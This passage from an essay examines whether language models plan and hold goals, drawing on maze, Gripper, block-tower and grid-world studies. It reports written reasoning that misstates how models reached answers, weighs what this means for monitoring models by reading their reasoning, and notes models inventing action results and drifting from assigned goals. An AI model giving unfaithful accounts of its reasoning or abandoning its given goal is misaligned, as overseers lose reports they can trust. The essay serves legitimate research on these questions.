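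Training on correct search records didn't guarantee correct reasoning either. On mazes with loops, the network wrote an invalid record before 19 per cent of its correct paths. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised its success rate from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of its correct answers that had valid records fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that the length of the records doesn't reflect how hard a maze is, but their results are mixed. On the type of maze the network had trained on, ranking mazes by record length gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.98). On an unfamiliar type, the rankings no longer matched. The network also solved only 5 of 100 boards in which the start and goal were in open space, and often wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. These boards are trivial for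 A\*, so the network seems to have learned what A\* records look like for familiar mazes rather than the search itself.

### How far the result extends

The test for a valid record was strict, since a single wrong entry made the whole record invalid. A person whose notes contain a mistake about one dead end may still use them to find the right path, and a network might too. In mazes without loops, 98 per cent of the correct paths produced by the network trained on correct records came after an entirely valid record, which is consistent with the network using the record to find the path. The strictness of the test doesn't explain the results with shuffled records, because those records had nothing to do with the maze.

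A more serious objection is that the networks with shuffled records were likely to learn to ignore what they wrote, because the records in their training never helped to find the path. A large language model is more likely to use its notes, because it learns from text in which conclusions usually depend on what comes before. Valmeekam and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by training an existing eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, in the same ways, and the results were largely consistent. But this additional training also taught the model to ignore the records. The experiments show that a network *can* plan well while writing irrelevant notes, but not how often ordinary reasoning models do so. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly claim only that written reasoning may have an interpretable meaning but doesn't need one.

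Other researchers attribute the gains from written reasoning to recognisable habits such as checking results, setting subgoals and going back after a mistake. If they are right, the content of the reasoning matters, though this may be true of only some models or tasks.

The mismatch also occurs in an ordinary language model. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also mislead. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises another example, in which Claude settles on the answer to a maths problem and then works out steps that lead to it. The reader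 compares this to the rhymes, where the model has the last word before it writes the line. In such a case, internal planning would make the written reasoning unreliable.

In Gripper, a comparison of loads in the written reasoning is weak evidence that the model used it to choose the second ball. The model might have picked `ball2` by habit and then written the comparison to match.

### Tests that would separate the two claims

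Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same three-room tasks under different conditions and looking at the second pick. They could have it answer without written reasoning, replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, or edit the reasoning so that it recommends taking `ball1` and `ball3` together. The results should depend on what the written reasoning contributes:

| Condition | Network needs no written reasoning | Network needs the extra tokens but not their content | Network uses the content |
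| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No written reasoning | `ball2` | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Irrelevant text | `ball2` | `ball2` | Often wrong |
| Edited recommendation | `ball2` | `ball2` | `ball3` |

Researchers could also cut the reasoning short at different points and have the model choose a ball. If it already chooses `ball2` reliably after the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't determine that choice.

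These tests have weaknesses. A model that chooses `ball2` without written reasoning may be using the grouping habit, so researchers would still need to change its activations to show internal planning. Irrelevant text could confuse a model that, unlike the maze networks, has never seen such text in training. And a model might follow the edited recommendation because it treats the text as an instruction, even if it normally chooses an action before writing. It would therefore help to edit a single fact as well, such as the destination of `ball3`, and check whether the plan changes to match.

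Some of these comparisons exist for other tasks. The maze study covers missing and irrelevant notes, though it varied them during training instead of editing the notes of a trained model. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested how far models can look ahead without written reasoning. Models had to find a path through a network of points in a single pass through their layers. Small models trained from scratch discovered methods that needed up to three steps of look-ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after extra training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in the prompt. Models that had discovered a method could apply it to paths needing up to eight steps, so finding a method seems harder than carrying it out.

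These limits suggest that a model must write something down, or learn a method from explicit examples, to solve problems that need much longer look-ahead. Xu takes this as support for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The maze experiment is a reason for caution, because its networks needed the extra tokens but did not need them to form a meaningful record. The two results are compatible because Xu's limit applies to a single pass, and the maze networks made thousands of passes.

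A step along a path is simpler than a Gripper action, which can change what the robot's hands hold, where the balls are and where the robot is. If the two were comparable, seven steps would be more than enough for the second pick in Gripper, because only four actions remain in the first delivery (a pick, a move and two drops).

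## Whether following a given goal is having a goal

A model that picks up `ball2` because it belongs in the same room as `ball1` may be looking ahead, but the goal still came from the prompt. Whether the model also *has* that goal is a further question. An argument that it does might run as follows:

1. The model reliably reaches the goals in its prompts by writing valid plans.
2. The best explanation is that it represents each goal and chooses actions because they lead to it.
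3. A system that does this has a goal.

So the model has a goal, at least while it is writing the plan.

In Grippers, o1-preview's only failure came when the balls were already in place, so testing it on standard tasks alone would have made it look more reliable than it was.

In Gripper, success is weak evidence that a system chooses actions because they lead to the goal. A simple loop that carries every ball from A to B never refers to the goal, and it succeeds on the standard tasks only because they all have the same goal. It fails if `ball1` has to be in B and the other three balls in A, so researchers can rule it out by varying the goal. But the Gripper program that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 would still succeed, because it looks up each ball's destination in the goal. The program never works out where an action leads, so it can't be choosing actions because they lead to the goal.

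The third premise also applies to classical planners. Breadth-first search, for example, represents the goal and chooses actions because they lead to it. Some philosophers would accept that such a program has a goal. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats a belief as a representation of how the world is, and holds that a desire can simply be a representation of a state to be reached. It argues that there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with both. Anyone who thinks this standard is too weak has to explain what else having a goal requires.

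### Goals as explanations of behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, regardless of how it works inside. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are two of its best-known defenders. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be attributed together, which makes a single mistake hard to interpret. If a model tries to pick up a ball with its left hand when that hand already holds one, it may not be trying to move the balls at all, or it may be trying to and wrongly believe the hand is free. Only its behaviour over many tasks can distinguish these explanations.

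Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a version of this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind give to the observed behaviour. In one version, every extra bit in a description halves its weight, so short explanations start with an advantage.

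A thermostat is a borderline case of having a goal, because the rule it follows, "heat when it's too cold", is about as short as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, is much easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is to win, while the rule it follows is a huge list of numbers.

Standard Gripper is closer to the thermostat. The agents in this calculation choose at random among equally good actions, so an agent that wants four balls in B produces each of the 384 shortest plans with probability 1/384, leaving aside an allowance for mistakes. A loop that takes the balls in numerical order and always uses the left hand first produces one plan with certainty. If a model writes that plan, the loop is the better explanation unless its description is at least about nine bits longer than the description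 of the goal. With 42 balls, this margin grows to about 212 bits. The agent's description could include the loop's ordering rule, but then the two descriptions would predict the same plan and differ little in length.

The comparison changes when the tasks vary, because a rule has to become more complicated to cover an unusable hand, balls that must be brought back and a third room, while the description "reaches the stated goal in the fewest actions" stays the same. Any rule that solved a wide range of Sokoban puzzles would probably be very long. An interpretationist should therefore treat success on varied Gripper tasks or Sokoban as stronger evidence that a model has a goal than any number of standard Gripper plans.

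The answer also depends on what counts as the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue it, and argues that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's prior commitments. In Gripper, one such commitment could be where to draw the boundary. The goal comes from outside if the boundary surrounds only the network, but it is part of the system from the start if the boundary includes the prompt.

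### Goals as inner states

According to *representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system has a goal only if an inner state represents that goal and plays the right part in producing the system's actions, so behaviour alone isn't enough. In Gripper, the best evidence of such a state would come from replacing the model's activations for one goal with those for another and checking whether its plan changes to match.

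The two views would treat the same results differently:

| Result in Gripper | Interpretationism | Representationalism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid plans for standard tasks | Weak evidence, because a loop predicts them as well | Weak evidence, because a loop needs no representation of the goal |
| Short valid plans for many goals, starting states and wordings | Strong evidence | Indirect evidence |
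| A probe reads the goal from the activations | No evidence without matching behaviour | Weak evidence, because the activations may only record the prompt |
| Swapping goals changes which balls the model delivers | Relevant only if it helps predict behaviour | Strong evidence |

A model might represent the goal and use it to choose actions, but keep making mistakes about what the robot's grippers are holding. A representationalist could still credit the model with the goal. An interpretationist would have more trouble doing so, since the failed plans might fit several goals or none.

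### An open verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both views to language models. They find strong evidence that the models have representations, but think it remains open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Some evidence that they do comes from economic games. In one, GPT-4 tended to request a smaller share of the money if it had previously played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein are more impressed by coding agents, which break a job into subgoals, test their code and change their approach when something fails.

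One objection to saying that the model has a goal is that the goal comes from the user's prompt. In Gripper, we can predict the plan about as well by assuming that the model does what its prompt asks as by assuming that it wants the balls in room B, so the supposed desire explains little. But getting a goal from someone else doesn't rule out having it, since a removal worker gets the destination from a customer and may still aim to get the boxes there.

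Goldstein and Levinstein also note that current agents start each session without any memory of the previous one, so no stable set of beliefs builds up. Within a session, training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what the model does, with no clear order of priority. The resulting dispositions may be shallow and sensitive to the prompt.

They think this instability may be the most serious threat. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as using various means to pursue one goal. They suggest two replies that deserve further work.

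One reply is that each session creates a separate agent. The agent in a chess session would have the goal of winning at chess, and no goal involving the poem that the same model wrote the day before. If so, differences in goals between sessions don't count against a model having goals, but differences within a session still do. A Gripper test would then have to change the wording or interrupt the robot halfway through a task.

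The other reply is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. If so, getting the balls into B is at most a means to that end. This is difficult to test because almost any answer could be an attempt to please. Researchers could at least check whether a model that writes an impossible pick represents the hand as full at that moment. If it does, what it writes differs from what it represents. If it doesn't, it has probably lost track of the hand.

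Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a network. For now, the two call the data inconclusive.

### More confident answers

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They reason that understanding the question requires knowing what the words mean, and that knowing anything requires having beliefs. They use similar connections to argue for other mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that they defend machine minds broadly but stay neutral on consciousness.

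Cappelen and Dever also discuss failures at Blocksworld, which critics have taken as evidence that language models were never planning. They call the general mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing the *Performance–Existence Fallacy*. Eight-year-olds fail many planning tasks, and nobody concludes that they have no plans. Adults sometimes fail at tasks that a child can do. A critic would therefore have to explain which tasks matter and why.

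This is a good reply to anyone who treats a few broken plans as decisive, but it doesn't show that correct plans are evidence of a goal. Someone watching the simple Gripper loop could also say that the robot wants the balls in B. Cappelen and Dever argue that such remarks about ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence, so they need a reason to treat the loop differently. The obvious reason is that ChatGPT can do a wide range of things, from translating languages to analysing data. Their case then depends on that range, and success in Gripper adds very little to it.

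*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical than Goldstein and Levinstein. It finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It considers the argument that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its inner states and the world. The paper argues that even if this is correct, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. Similarly, the line `drop ball1 roomb left` could be about `ball1` without the model intending to put the ball anywhere.

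### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask a narrower question that experiments can answer: how fully does a model use its abilities for the goal in its prompt? A weak model that does its best should count as more goal-directed than a strong one that makes little effort. Their score is

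(R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R\* is the result to expect if the model fully used the abilities it has. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

The tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate which tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the main task.

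Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If careful measuring would raise the average to 16.8 cm, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm, the model scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

In a second task, the model has to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, using heights given in the prompt. In a third, it also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the status updates sometimes include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines building with uncertain heights.

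The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

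The models ranked much the same in all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly general about a model. It also differs from success at the task. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but lost that advantage when it also had to work out what to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

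A high score doesn't establish that a model has a goal in the sense the argument requires. A fixed program that measured every block ten times, whether or not it had a tower to build, could score 1. A low score is ambiguous too, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions.

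Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Their example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so an observer can't tell searching from wandering at random. If the mouse reaches some cheese, an observer still can't tell from its route whether it wanted that piece, any cheese or just something to eat.

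A plan in Gripper can fail to reveal a model's goal in two ways. If the task has no solution, no sequence of actions is better than another, so only a statement that the task is unsolvable can be informative. If the task is an ordinary one, a model whose goal is to have the balls in room B writes the same plan as a model whose goal is to have the balls *and the robot* there. Starting with all the balls in B and the robot in room A would distinguish them, because only the second model would move the robot. A new test can always separate two particular goals, but no finite set of tests rules out every alternative. This is more a reason to be cautious about exactly which goal a model has than a reason to stop measuring.

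### A later test in grid worlds

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine both kinds of evidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, would make a memorised route fail, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

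The model was worse at ignoring a useless object. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would do so about half the time. The stated goal apparently guided most, but not all, of its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

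Probes could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate position of the goal. Of the model's poor moves, 58 per cent would have been good ones on the recovered map. Some of its mistakes may therefore have come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. But there were only four possible moves, and often two were good, so many of these matches could be chance.

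The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. This worked only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it writes its move. As with a goal swap in Gripper, such broad changes may have the same effect as replacing the prompt or the answer, so these preliminary experiments don't show that the model uses a separate representation of the goal.

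### What plan-writing tests leave out

A model that writes a complete plan in advance never has to react to anything. Having a goal should matter most when something goes wrong, so a better test would have the model act one step at a time while the experimenter interferes.

Suppose the robot has delivered two of four balls and returned to A when the simulator puts `ball1` back in A. The shortest way to finish then takes nine actions instead of five. A model reciting its original plan would leave `ball1` behind, while one pursuing the goal should fetch it. But a loop that checks for balls before every trip would fetch it too, so this test can rule out recitation but can't distinguish pursuing the goal from following a routine. To help separate those, the user could cancel the delivery of the last two balls halfway through the task, since a loop that empties room A would deliver them anyway.

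Interference can also come from a competing goal. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every model it tested as an agent drifted from its goal to some extent under pressure. In one setting, an agent whose goal was to reduce emissions first had to make profits as a means to that end. The longer it spent making profits, the more it drifted. Explicit instructions to ignore competing goals considerably reduced the drift.

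*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models kept to their goal under similar pressure in a simulated stock market. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued to drift. So the newer models often held on to an earlier objective, though what they had just read could still displace it. This qualifies the claim in *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) that models rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt at every turn.

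Persistence makes sense only while the goal can be reached. In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a tower of blocks collapses partway through, and they counted rebuilding it as a sign of goal-directedness. If the tower were bound to collapse every time, a sensible builder would eventually stop. In Gripper, the simulator could return `ball1` to A after every delivery. The simple loop would run forever, while a model that acts for the sake of the goal should notice the pattern and report that it can't finish. Older models rarely recognised that a task was unsolvable, even when it was fixed from the start. A model could pass this test by giving up at the first setback, so researchers would have to combine it with tasks where trying again works.

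Researchers need to reword goals carefully, because a small change in wording can alter the goal. "Every ball should end up in B" and "B is where all the balls belong" require the same plans, but "Leave no ball in A" lets the robot finish with two balls still in its hands, which cuts the shortest plan for four balls from 11 actions to 9. Researchers could also add two balls to room A that the goal doesn't mention, as a Gripper version of the useless key. A plan that also puts them in B is still valid, but it needs at least 17 actions instead of 11.
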